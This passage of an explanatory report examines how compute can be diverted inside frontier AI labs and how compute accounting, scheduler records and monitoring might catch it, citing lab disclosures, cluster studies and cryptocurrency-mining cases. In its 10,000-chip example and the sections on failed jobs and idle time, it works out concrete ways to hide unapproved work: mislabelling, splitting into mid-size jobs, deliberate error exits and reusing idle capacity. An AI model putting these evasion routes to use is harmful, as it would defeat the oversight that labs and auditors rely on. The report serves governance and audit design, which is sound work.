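# How much computing power can be diverted inside AI labs, and how compute accounting can limit it

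## What compute diversion is and how computing power is counted

Compute diversion is the use of a company's computing power, or compute, for a purpose other than the one the company approved or declared. It matters most at the frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each runs hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and some run more than a million. The same chips can train a new model, run a researcher's experiment, use a trained model to answer customers' questions (called inference), or do work that no one in charge knows about.

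Outsiders have begun to ask AI labs to account for their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, treats the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to follow. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's reason, which is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". This is a fair description of the total amount of compute, but much less so of what the chips are doing.

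### Who can divert compute

An employee acting alone can divert compute by using chips provided for one job to run another. This harms the employer, which can in principle identify it simply by comparing what ran with what a manager approved. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can do the same with the access that staff give them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

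An executive with authority over allocation can move thousands of chips with a single instruction, and the usage records may still be fully accurate. The move is a diversion if it breaks a commitment that the executive was not free to set aside, such as a board decision, a promise to a research team or a duty to shareholders. Detecting this kind of diversion requires knowing what the commitment was, because searching the logs for unusual jobs will not reveal it.

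A company as a whole can also use compute in ways that differ from what it told outsiders. Everyone inside may be following orders, and the internal accounts may be correct, while the published ones are wrong. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regular public accounts of compute, and lists deception by executives and conspiracies unknown to the leadership among the risks that publication would not remove. Dean and Larsen also expect self-interest to help somewhat, since a chief executive who signs such an account has a reason to find out whether it is true.

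### Chip-hours, FLOP and idle chips

The basic unit for counting computing power is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip reserved or used for one hour. (It is called a GPU-hour when the chip is a GPU, the most common type.) A company with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips has 168,000 chip-hours available in a week, since a week has 168 hours. If it reserves 500 of those chips for a training run all week, the run uses 84,000 chip-hours.

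Chip-hours measure how much hardware a job occupied. To measure how much arithmetic it did, engineers count FLOP, single operations on decimal numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), written by a research organisation that tracks the hardware behind AI, takes the H100's rated speed as 1,979 teraFLOP per second, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations, on numbers stored in 8 bits. Real jobs run slower, because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of the rated speed that a job achieves is its utilisation. With an assumed utilisation of 40%, the training run comes to

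84,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

At 20% utilisation, the same run would do half the arithmetic in the same number of chip-hours. Someone who sees only the chip-hours therefore cannot tell whether a training run is badly tuned or is sharing its chips with other work.

Fleets also mix chips of very different speeds, so they need a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which converts each chip by its rated speed. By Epoch AI's figures, an Nvidia GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, and an Amazon Trainium2, rated at 1,299 teraFLOP per second, counts as about 0.66. An hour missing from a GB200 is therefore nearly as much computing as four hours missing from a Trainium2, and a company that only counts chips could badly understate a loss. The conversion is rough because it uses rated speeds in one number format, and a chip that is fast in 8-bit arithmetic may compare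 less well in another format.

Another category is idle compute, in which Dean and Larsen include chips held as spares in case others fail, chips that are down, and new racks that have not started work. They put it at 7% in an invented example of a public account, so the figure is not a measured rate. Epoch AI does not model utilisation or idle time. It counts chips as in "use" if they were installed and available.

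### What the sum can and cannot catch

The idea of adding all this up to check on a developer dates from 2020, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues looked for ways to let outsiders check AI companies' claims about their own work in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They recommended that a lab account for the compute used in a single project in as much detail as feasible, and report whether others could do the same. An auditor might then find unreported activity by noticing that an organisation had more computing power available than it reported using. They thought the accounts would also help employees, who can more easily hold their employer to its commitments if they know how it uses its compute. The obstacles they acknowledged included the lack of a standard method, the cost, and the difficulty of comparing arithmetic done at different precision.

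Extended from one project to a whole fleet, the check rests on an identity:

**available chip-hours = recorded use by purpose + recorded idle time + unexplained remainder**

If somebody uses 30 of the example company's 1,000 chips all week (5,040 chip-hours) for a project that nobody approved, the outcome depends on what goes into the log.

| Chip-hours in the week | Project left out of the log | Project logged as an experiment |
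|---|---|---|
| Training run | 84,000 | 84,000 |
| Serving customers | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Experiments | 25,200 | 30,240 |
| Recorded idle time | 11,760 | 11,760 |
| Unexplained remainder | 5,040 | 0 |
| Available | 168,000 | 168,000 |

If the project is missing from the log, 3% of the fleet is unaccounted for and an auditor knows to ask about it. But if the project is logged as an experiment, the recorded hours still add up to the total. More precise arithmetic doesn't help, because relabelling moves hours from one line to another without changing the sum. Complete logs and a trustworthy total therefore address unrecorded use, but mislabelled use calls for workload classification, which means determining what a job really was from its code, its data, its physical traces or the people who ran it.

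Even for unrecorded use, the identity works only if the company measures idle time directly and records it truthfully. If the company instead calculates idle hours by subtracting recorded use from the total, the remainder is always zero, so the check cannot detect unrecorded use. A false entry for idle time can also hide a running job just as effectively as a false entry under "experiments".

The figure for total computing power must also come from someone other than the people whose use is in question. If a company leaves out a whole data centre and the work done there, its recorded use will still match its total. Rented hardware helps because the supplier keeps its own records. Unaccounted-for computing power does not prove wrongdoing, since crashed jobs and faulty logging also produce it. An auditor therefore has to accept some margin of error, and a diversion smaller than that margin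 will go undetected.

Mislabelling looks like the harder of the two problems at a frontier lab. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think it likely that these companies already track compute meticulously, because it costs so much and because large training runs need months of planning and dedicated reservations. They see sorting the uses into categories as the main difficulty in reporting compute. They list seven categories: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. A job can plausibly fit more than one of these.

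When a category of work carries a penalty, people have an incentive to label their work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that goes into making models more capable, and they require a definition that holds up even when companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to stay out of the category. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities research escape the limit. Mislabelling can therefore range from a researcher's false description of a job to a company's convenient reading of the word "safety", which may involve no outright lie.

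Unrecorded use still matters. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any restriction on AI research, even one that never mentions compute, fails if a company can do the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Arguing about how compute is labeled is worthwhile only if the total is complete.

### How large the fleets are

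Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the chips available to the five developers for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, regardless of who owns the chips.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
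| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These are all estimates rather than counts of chips, and the evidence behind them varies greatly in quality. The estimate for OpenAI is among the better ones. The company disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, divided the power by what a server draws per chip, and converted the result to H100-equivalents. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and plausible rental prices, gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the first.

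Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Because the memo may be biased, Epoch AI widens the range. It also had to guess what share of Anthropic's chips were Trainium2, which deliver less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest. The spending figures fit less well here. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, though by the memo's figures it had roughly three quarters as much power. Capacity that arrived late in the year, or cheaper chips, might explain the gap.

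For Google and Meta, the difficulty is estimating how much of the parent company's computing power goes to its AI lab. Google owned chips worth about 5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that 69% were running and the rest had been sold but not yet installed. It assigns 46% of the running chips to DeepMind, a figure that takes a good deal of inference from a remark by Google's finance chief about the share that goes to the cloud business. It uses a similar method for Meta, assigning about half the running chips to the AI lab and the rest to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI calls that split "vibe-sy" in its documentation. SpaceXAI's figure is firmer because its chips are mostly in two data centres near Memphis about which SpaceX has published details, although the median is 635,000 in the documentation and 615,000 in the announcement.

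Which chips belong to a developer's fleet is also debatable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own cloud services, and counting the chips that run those models can change an estimate by 10–25%. When assessing diversion, it makes sense to count only the chips a developer controls, because it cannot divert chips that it cannot reassign to research.

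Estimates like these show how much computing power even a small share of a fleet represents. One percent of OpenAI's fleet is about 17,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model in 2024. But the estimates are too imprecise to use as the "available" side of the identity. The 90% range for OpenAI is over 900,000 H100-equivalents wide, more than fifty times that 1%. An outsider who wants to find a small diversion therefore needs actual hardware records.

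The fleets have also grown since. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets to keep growing faster than the world's total stock of AI chips. Because chips are arriving and changing hands so quickly, an annual figure for available compute would be wrong for most of the year, and an auditor would need weekly or fortnightly totals.

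### What the compute goes to

Anthropic's IPO filing provides the newest evidence on how a developer divides its compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that at most 27% of this spending went to serving customers, down from 44%, and at most another 7% went to free access to Claude. The outlet estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

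These are shares of spending, and shares of chip-hours could differ if some work runs on cheaper chips. Outsiders know least about the largest share, research and internal use, because it is documented only in the company's own records, while sales to customers also produce invoices. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

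Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. Its evidence on the split between experiments and final training runs, which produce the models for release, dates from 2024. Research and training took a larger share of OpenAI's compute that year, and most of that share went to research and experiments. The proportions may well have changed since then. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many developers also stopped disclosing the compute used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

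If experiments still use most of the computing power, mislabelled use is harder to catch. A final training run is one enormous job with a plan, a reservation and many people waiting for the result. Experiments are numerous and varied, and many fail, so an extra one with a vague description is unlikely to stand out.

Anthropic has also broken down its research compute by purpose. Mint reports that about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work in the week of 13–20 July 2026. Within the portion of that research driven by AI, the safety share was about 12%. The company took these measurements itself, they cover only one week, and they depend on what it counts as safety work. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal systems and data so they can monitor such figures.

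## How Google and Ai2 share out and record compute

Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its chips among its teams, and the other frontier developers publish little on the subject. The fullest public accounts come from people who worked at Google and from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that described its system in October 2026. Ai2 is far smaller than a frontier developer, with about 150 researchers sharing a few thousand GPUs. But its engineers explain in detail what went wrong with their old system, and most of those problems would arise anywhere chips are scarce.

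### Google's credits and the move to central allocation

Until 2023 Google had two AI labs. DeepMind, in London, had a more top-down structure, while researchers at Google Brain pursued their own projects with little supervision. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes how Brain shared out chips, based on interviews with the former researchers Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices moved with demand. Researchers could pool their credits, and Goldie remembers people using the credits of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

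David Luan, who led Google's work on large language models for a year, calls this the "Brain Credit Marketplace" in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* (2024). He says anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to "convince like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work". Luan thinks this is why OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, beat Google to GPT-3. He has an obvious interest in that account, but in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* (2026), Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, said he would "somewhat agree" with it. Dean had written a one-page memo saying it was stupid to split Google's compute and its best people among separate model projects. The memo led to Gemini, the company's flagship model.

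The market made it hard to use a lot of compute quietly, because many people had to agree to give up some of their own for a big job. It was less useful as a record of who used the chips. When one researcher runs a job on a sleeping colleague's credits, a ledger of credits shows only whose credits were spent.

After Google merged the labs in 2023, leaders decided more of how compute was allocated. Individual researchers still have a shared pool, according to Dai, but it shrinks whenever the company trains a large model. In 2024, one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, so some people gave up their work. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, says that researchers who joined a big training run could expect compute and promotion, while those who stayed out might get no chips.

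Dai adds that researchers who want more compute now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini, since leaders find those easier to support. If calling work "useful for Gemini" helps researchers get chips, they will describe their work that way whenever they plausibly can, which affects how anyone reading the records later should interpret those descriptions.

Several researchers say they have left Google over compute. Dai wanted to build models that understand images better, concluded that he could not get the chips for it inside Google, and founded a startup. Goldie says Google offered her more compute to stay, but she left and says she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Both founders now compete with Google for staff and investors, so they have reasons to tell the story this way. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by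 selling the AI chips* relays a similar report from CNBC, in which researchers complain that they cannot get chips that Google rents to outside customers.

The best-known case involves Noam Shazeer, whom Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back from the company he had founded. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. The article also reports, from unnamed sources, that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation process to give compute to projects he considers important. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, was reportedly frustrated that long-term research got so little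 compute.

In May 2026, Google responded to the Bloomberg report by saying that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to the most important priorities, and that it balances customers' needs against long-term research. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has said that leaders focus on making sure DeepMind has what it needs to build the best models. Google's response came months before the article about Shazeer's note, so it does not address that article. Both accounts can be true, because a founder can overrule a rigorous process.

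None of these people accuses Google of diversion. As far as anyone has reported, the people who moved the chips had the authority to move them.

### Whether scarcity deters diversion

Competition for chips may make large diversions at Google harder to hide. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher outside the company, told Bloomberg that every one of Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself, "has three suitors". If somebody took a few thousand of them for a private project, other teams would wait longer and would presumably ask why. Brain's market is the strongest example, since about twenty people there might have noticed a giant job. Senior managers also monitor compute use. According to ARPU, a newsletter, chief executive Pichai said in an interview that he spends an hour each week reviewing which projects and teams use which compute. If that is right, an unfamiliar project with thousands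 of chips would have to escape his notice.

I would not put much weight on this, because a colleague who is waiting for chips knows only that somebody else has them.

The researchers whose projects Google paused in 2024 knew that a large training run had displaced them, but they could not verify its purpose. Shazeer's team learned that its chips had gone to another project, but that alone would not show the team what the project used them for.

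The deterrent is weaker still when executives regularly move compute around, because losing chips is then ordinary and a complaint about it sounds like any other complaint about priorities. A project leader with a generous allocation could also use part of it for something else without leaving anyone else with fewer chips than before. Scarcity therefore probably restrains a junior employee who would have to take chips from other people much more than it restrains the leader of a favoured project.

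Scarcity also gives people a reason to cheat, and at Ai2 they did.

### How Ai2's scheduler works

A scheduler is the software that decides which job runs on which chips, and when. It is also where most records of compute use begin. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (2026) covers clusters of 88 to 1,024 GPUs, on which researchers at any moment want two to three times as many GPUs as there are. The engineers who run them follow four metrics, each built on the one before:

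- **Availability** is how often the hardware is healthy and ready for work.
- **Occupancy** is the fraction of available time assigned to a job.
- **Impact** is how often the most valuable jobs are the ones that get the chips.
- **Utilisation** is the fraction of the GPUs' capacity that a job uses while it runs.

A job that holds a GPU without using it counts fully towards occupancy. Only utilisation shows that the GPU is idle, and impact depends on someone's judgement of the job's value.

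Ai2's old scheduler ranked jobs by priority. Users could also protect a job from preemption, in which the scheduler stops a running job to make room for a more important one. Each team could protect only a limited number of GPUs at once, but it could run unprotected jobs beyond that limit if GPUs were free. Debugging jobs took too long to start, so some researchers kept empty jobs running on GPUs and connected to them when needed, which Ai2 calls "squatting". Users gave up nothing by choosing high priority, so eventually only high-priority jobs ran.

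Ai2's engineers repeat an older example of the problem from a 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues, which introduced a method for sharing computing resources fairly. A search company gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee high utilisation, so users added infinite loops to their code to keep utilisation high. A check on how busy the chips are would catch Ai2's squatters but miss those users.

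Ai2 first gave important projects their own GPUs, but these sat idle whenever a project had nothing ready to run, while other teams waited. The new system gives out GPU time instead, and it works in three steps.

Before anyone submits a job, managers set budgets that divide GPU time by percentage among the projects and researchers they are responsible for. In *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례*, a Korean summary of the post, Park (2026) gives an example in which Program A gets 70% of a cluster and Project A1 gets half of that. A1 is entitled to 35% of the whole cluster, however many other projects are in the queue. On a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, that is 58,800 of the 168,000 GPU-hours in a week.

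The scheduler then uses these shares to decide whose job runs next, a method called fair-share scheduling. The version NVIDIA describes for its own software also tracks past use. Teams that have recently used a lot of GPU time move down the queue for anything beyond their guaranteed quota, and teams that have been waiting move up. Without this tracking, one team can run job after job while another with the same entitlement waits indefinitely.

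Under time-slicing, each job gets a guaranteed minimum running time once it starts, after which the scheduler may stop it to let another job in. Time-slicing also lets the system clear a faulty machine without anyone negotiating with the owner of the job on it, and repairs that needed a person to step in fell by 74%. Interactive sessions became less convenient because they are now protected from being stopped for at most eight hours.

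Researchers draw protected time from a budget. A job without budget can still run, but the scheduler may stop it at any time. Park reports that in a 30-day trial, teams received 98% of the GPU time they had been promised, and the worst-served of 15 allocations received 90%. Occupancy was 98% both before and after the change. The time within which 90% of debugging jobs started fell from two hours to 30 seconds. Large jobs can still wait a long time because free GPUs are scattered across machines, a problem Ai2 is investigating.

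The cluster's occupancy was the same when some of its GPUs were running empty jobs, so occupancy alone is poor evidence that chips are doing what they should.

Budgets are a better deterrent than scarcity. Under the old system, a squatter made everyone in the queue wait longer. Now the squatter's hours come out of their own team's budget, so teammates have a reason to find out where the hours went. But a team leader who wants to run something unapproved can use a budget they already control, because management approves the project's share in advance and nobody has to approve each job.

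### What the records contain

Two other studies show what a scheduler's records look like in practice. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters, one with 16,000 GPUs and one with 8,000. The records cover 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses six months of records from an Alibaba cluster with 155,410 GPUs, shared by 81 departments. These records leave out the training of Alibaba's biggest models, which usually runs on separate clusters.

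The entries differ in how far an auditor can rely on them, mostly because they come from different places.

| Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of chips, start and end times | The scheduler, which assigned them |
| Project or team charged | The account the user submits the job under |
| How the job ended | The program's own exit code, the scheduler or a hardware check |
| How busy the chips were | Monitoring software on the machine |
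| Type of job and type of model | The user, at Alibaba |
| What the job was for | Usually nobody |

The first row, the account charged, is hard for an ordinary user to falsify. It reliably shows which project's budget the job used, and an auditor can compare it with the budget that managers approved. It doesn't show whether the job belonged to that project, which is a question for workload classification.

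Alibaba's records come closest to showing a job's purpose, since they label each job as training, development, or one of two kinds of inference. But users supply these labels themselves, and the labels are broad. About three-quarters of the work in development jobs has the model type "Dev", which means only that the model is still under development. That is enough detail for Li and colleagues, who want to schedule jobs efficiently, but an auditor looking for unapproved research would learn almost nothing from it.

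Google's published measure of its own fleet has the same limitation. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) divides the productivity of Google's TPUs into scheduling goodput, runtime goodput and program goodput, so that engineers can see which layer of the system is losing time. All three measure how efficiently the work runs, so an unapproved project that ran smoothly would improve the score.

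A single project can also appear in the records as many jobs. At Meta, the scheduler ends any job after seven days and may preempt one after two hours, so a training run that lasts several weeks has several entries. An auditor has to link these entries to see how large the run was.

### Idle chips and failed jobs

Published rates of idle time vary widely. Kokolis and colleagues report average utilisation of 83% on Meta's larger cluster and 85% on the smaller one. They appear to mean the share of the cluster in use rather than the speed of the chips, which would make the figures comparable to Ai2's 98% occupancy. At Alibaba, a new scheduling system raised the share of GPUs allocated to users from 68% to 93%.

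These chips were idle even though people wanted them. Li and colleagues found that free GPUs were often scattered across servers, had too few ordinary processors beside them, or were too far apart on the network for jobs that needed fast connections. Departments also reserved more GPUs than they normally needed, in case traffic surged or something failed. Around midnight this reserve reached as much as 10,000 GPU-hours. Alibaba now fills some of the gaps with cheaper jobs that it can interrupt.

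Runway, a company that trains video models, does something similar. Kafonek and Dorsey (2026), in *No Idle GPUs*, describe reserved quotas for critical work and a shared queue whose jobs use whatever capacity the quota owners leave idle. Utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points. Using more than one's quota also becomes normal, so it no longer suggests to an auditor that anything is wrong.

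Chips also sit idle during jobs that have already started. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at a task, the chips that generate the attempts and the chips that update the model often have to wait for each other. Tarre (2026), in *Google Cloud time-slices accelerators for RL training*, reports that chips assigned to such jobs were idle about 60% of the time in early tests. Software that let separate jobs take turns on the same chips cut this to about 30%. Inference can leave even more capacity unused. At Alibaba, the median utilisation of the GPUs' processors in jobs serving live users was 6%. The older kinds of model that do most of this work tend to underuse both the processors and the memory, while generative models often fill the memory but leave the processors idle.

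Failed jobs are common too. On Meta's larger cluster, 60% of jobs completed, 24% failed, and the scheduler preempted 10%. About 7,200 jobs were submitted a day, so roughly 1,700 failed daily. Hardware faults hit only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of running time, because a job on thousands of GPUs is far more likely to have a fault than a job on one. Much less of the work was lost, since large jobs save their progress regularly.

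A failed job is therefore no reason for suspicion, and someone could use a failure to hide an unapproved job. Meta's scheduler marks a job as failed when the program exits with an error code, which the program's author can arrange. An unapproved job that did its work and then exited with an error would be one of 1,700 failed jobs that day. The records also don't show how much of a job's time was productive. Kokolis and colleagues say they have no reliable way to track, across the whole cluster, the time that jobs spend restarting or repeating lost work.

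### A few large jobs use most of the time

More than 90% of jobs on Meta's clusters used less than one eight-GPU server, and together they took less than 10% of GPU time. Jobs on 256 GPUs or more took over 66% of GPU time on the larger cluster and 52% on the smaller one. Fewer than 1% of jobs ran on about 4,000 GPUs, and they used 12% of GPU time.

The number of jobs is therefore a poor measure of the amount of compute. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory data centre used only for developing language models. One of its two clusters recorded 664,000 GPU jobs and the other 20,000. If an auditor sampled jobs at random from both, almost all of the sample would come from the first cluster.

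Reviewing the largest jobs first makes more sense. At Meta's larger cluster, reviewing every job on 256 GPUs or more would cover two-thirds of the GPU time while skipping the great majority of jobs. The remaining third is spread across too many jobs to review easily, and a careful person would hide a diversion there.

### A cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, of which 500 are down for repair. The scheduler has assigned 98% of the other 9,500 to jobs, the occupancy Ai2 reports. Reinforcement-learning jobs occupy 1,000 chips but leave them idle 60% of the time, researchers are holding 60 chips with empty jobs, and somebody is using 300 chips for an unapproved project recorded as an ordinary experiment. All these figures except the 98% and the 60% are assumptions.

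| Average state of the chips | Chips | Chip-hours in a week | What the scheduler shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down for repair | 500 | 84,000 | Unavailable |
| Free | 190 | 31,920 | Unassigned |
| Held by empty jobs | 60 | 10,080 | Occupied |
| Waiting inside reinforcement-learning jobs | 600 | 100,800 | Occupied |
| Unapproved project | 300 | 50,400 | Occupied |
| Other work | 8,350 | 1,402,800 | Occupied |
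| **Total** | **10,000** | **1,680,000** | |

The scheduler shows the 690 chips that are out of use, but not the 660 that are assigned to jobs but idle. Software that monitors how busy the chips are would find most of those. The 300 chips on the unapproved project are busy, so they would look normal in both the scheduler and the monitoring software.

High occupancy does prevent someone from running the project on free chips without an entry in the scheduler, because only 190 would be free, too few for the job. At the 83% occupancy Meta reported, about 1,600 would be free. An administrator might instead use the 500 chips listed as down for repair, which the scheduler would continue to show as unavailable. But on a full cluster, most people would find it easier to submit the project under a false description.

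They would also have to choose what size of job to submit. If the cluster's occupied time divides up as it did on Meta's larger cluster, then:

- A single job on 300 chips is among the few large jobs that a reviewer would check first.
- Jobs smaller than one server have less than 10% of the time, or under 931 chips. The project would be about a third of that or more, and someone following the totals might well notice the increase.
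- Jobs between those sizes have roughly a quarter of the time, or about 2,200 chips. The project could run as 38 jobs of eight chips each and make up about 14% of the category.

The middle category is the best place to hide diverted compute, but it limits what the compute can be used for. Thirty-eight separate jobs can't train one large model whose chips must all communicate constantly, though they can run small experiments, generate training data or serve copies of an existing model.

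The unapproved project could also use the idle time inside jobs. If software like Google Cloud's cut the waiting in the reinforcement-learning jobs from 60% to 30%, it would free the equivalent of 300 chips, as much as the whole project uses. Whoever controlled that software could run the project without making anyone wait longer, so colleagues competing for chips would have no reason to complain. Only the monitoring software would show that the chips were busy 70% of the time instead of 40%.

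## Staff who used their employers' computers for their own projects

The 300-chip project in that example is invented, but staff have used their employers' computers for their own projects, and the best-documented cases involve cryptocurrency. In currencies such as bitcoin, computers compete to solve a puzzle that secures the shared record of transactions, and the winner receives new coins. This is called mining, and it lets someone with access to chips make money without customers, data or colleagues.

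### Mining on an employer's machines

A researcher mined bitcoin on supercomputers at two universities, using computer time paid for by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF Office of Inspector General (2014) valued the time at more than $150,000 and the coins at between $8,000 and $10,000. The researcher worked remotely and reached one machine through a mirror site in Europe, possibly to hide what he was doing. He said he was running tests, but neither university had authorised any. The office learned of the mining from reports, but does not say who made them or when the mining took place.

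Six months later, in its *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014*, the office recommended barring the researcher from federal funding for three years, though it lacked the evidence to establish criminal intent. He eventually accepted an 18-month exclusion and 100 hours of community service. The office reported in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) that an auction of the coins then brought NSF almost $820,000. That was more than five times the cost of the computer time, because bitcoin's price had risen.

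Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, hired a contractor in January 2018 to archive data and support software, which gave him access to its servers and supercomputers. The Australian Federal Police, in *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), estimate that he mined about A$9,400 in cryptocurrency and cost the agency at least A$76,000. Information Age's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty* dates the mining to January and February 2018. CSIRO noticed that its systems were seriously impaired and called the police, who searched the man's home in March. A court gave him a 15-month sentence to serve in the community, with 300 hours of community service.

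Three employees of the nuclear weapons centre at Sarov, a closed Russian city, mined bitcoin from May to September 2017, mostly at night and on idle computers. They caused $17,700 in damage, according to court materials cited in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). A defence lawyer said the group had written software to avoid detection (FinTech Global, *Russian nuclear scientist fined $7,000 for using a super computer*). But mining requires a connection to the Bitcoin network, and the centre normally kept its supercomputer offline for security. The centre caught the group after they connected the machine to the internet (Nextgov, *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin*, 2018).

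In a statement quoted by Morris (2018), the centre called this an "unsanctioned attempt" at private use. That wording doesn't show whether the three earned anything. One got three years and three months in a penal colony, another got a suspended sentence, and the third was fined about $7,000.

In October 2025 a US judge ordered a former employee of Digital River, an e-commerce company, to repay more than $45,000 for mining cryptocurrency on machines rented through the company's Amazon cloud account. The judge also put him on probation for three years. *Cryptojacking Scandal* (2025), published on the news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, gives his gain as $5,895.

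| Case | Cost to the owner | Value of the coins at the time | Coins as a share of cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF-funded supercomputers | Over $150,000 | $8,000–10,000 | 7% |
| CSIRO | At least A$76,000 | About A$9,400 | 12% |
| Sarov | $17,700 | – | – |
| Digital River | Over $45,000 (restitution) | $5,895 | 13% |

Mining at these rates makes sense only if someone else pays for the compute. The sums are also tiny compared with the capacity of a frontier fleet. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, $150,000 buys 75,000 chip-hours, which OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in under three minutes. The US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* describes an outsider who took far more than any of these employees. He defrauded two cloud companies of more than $3.5 million worth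 of computing to mine coins worth nearly $1 million.

### What gave the miners away

CSIRO noticed a failing system, and Sarov noticed an unauthorized internet connection. Neither seems to have compared the hours its machines ran with the hours they were supposed to run. That comparison might well have exposed the group at Sarov, because supposedly idle computers were busy at night for five months. Competition for chips did not protect Sarov, because the group took capacity that nobody else wanted.

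Cryptocurrency mining leaves traces that other computing does not. The programs are recognisable, they have to exchange data with the currency's network, and the coins end up in an account that investigators can look for. An unapproved AI experiment uses the same software as the approved experiments around it, and often the same data. It can run entirely inside the company's network, and its output is a file of results or model weights among thousands of similar files. A company that is good at catching miners may therefore be no better than others at finding a private training run.

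Even when an investigator recognises the program, whether running it was misuse depends on whether it was approved. The University of Michigan's policy on *Cryptocurrency Mining* forbids mining on its systems but exempts research and coursework that faculty have approved. The researcher on the NSF-funded machines tried to use this ambiguity by saying he was running tests, and investigators could not establish criminal intent even though he had produced coins. The same excuse would be much harder to disprove at an AI lab, where most researchers run tests as part of their job.

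*Wind farm worker sentenced after turning turbines into a secret crypto mine* (Cluley, 2025) describes a technical manager at a Dutch wind-farm operator who secretly installed cryptocurrency mining machines at two of its sites. He took the company's electricity rather than its compute, so even a complete account of the company's own chips would not have revealed the mining. The company could have detected it only by checking power use or inspecting the buildings.

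### Sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed it had dismissed an intern for allegedly interfering with the training of AI models. Fortune (2024) reports that posts about the incident had already spread widely on Chinese social media.

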